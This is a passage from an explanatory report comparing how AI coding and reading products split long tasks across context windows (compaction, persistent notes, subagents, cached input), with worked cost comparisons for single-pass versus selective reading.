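Products for long tasks already divide text between contexts. For years the usual method was compaction. Its main weakness, according to OpenAI, is that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed.

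OpenAI introduced an alternative in its coding agent, Codex, with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. For example, if a test fails again two days after the agent fixed a bug, the agent can look up the original error message. The notes and searchable windows resemble ReadAgent's gists and pages. The feature was experimental and optional at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

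In Google's Antigravity, Gemini 4 Neon can orchestrate parallel subagents running Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday tasks. The original RLM experiments paired GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in much the same way. Google also advertises that Neon can combine documents, spreadsheets, audio and video in a single million-token window. Google therefore markets the same model for both agentic and single-pass reading.

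Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" and improving its work with its own notes. The model's window holds one million tokens, so a task of several million needs more than one window. The claim is therefore about a model working with some form of external memory and is not a single-pass result.

### Why companies divide the work

The use of subagents and compaction in major products is weak evidence that divided reading is more accurate, because companies would have good reasons to build these features even if they lowered accuracy slightly.

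Google's teams have seen Gemini 4 Carbon run for days on a single engineering problem, and the messages, files and test results from such a session can exceed any context window. A single pass over everything is then impossible, so the model has to compact its context, use searchable notes or stop.

Speed is another reason to use subagents. Ten of them can each read a tenth of a code base at the same time, so the user gets an answer sooner, even if it is no better.

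Cost also favors agents that read selectively. A single pass over a million tokens costs $10 in input alone with GPT-6 Astra and $8 with the Claude model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If an agent finds the right 50,000 tokens with a search, reading them costs a twentieth as much. The difference grows in long sessions, because the model processes its history again at every step. Processing a 500,000-token history at each of 100 steps takes 50 million input tokens, which cost $150 at Neon's standard price. Compacting the history to 50,000 tokens would reduce that to $15.

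Prices can also favour the single pass. Google charges $0.15 per million tokens for input that Neon has recently processed and stored. If all of the history in that example came from storage, the 100 steps would cost $7.50 without any compaction. A user who asks many questions about one million-token document gets the same discount, paying $3 for the first question and about 15 cents for each later one, plus the output. Stored input offers much of the saving that MemWalker and ReadAgent got from reusing their summaries, while keeping the full text in the model's context.
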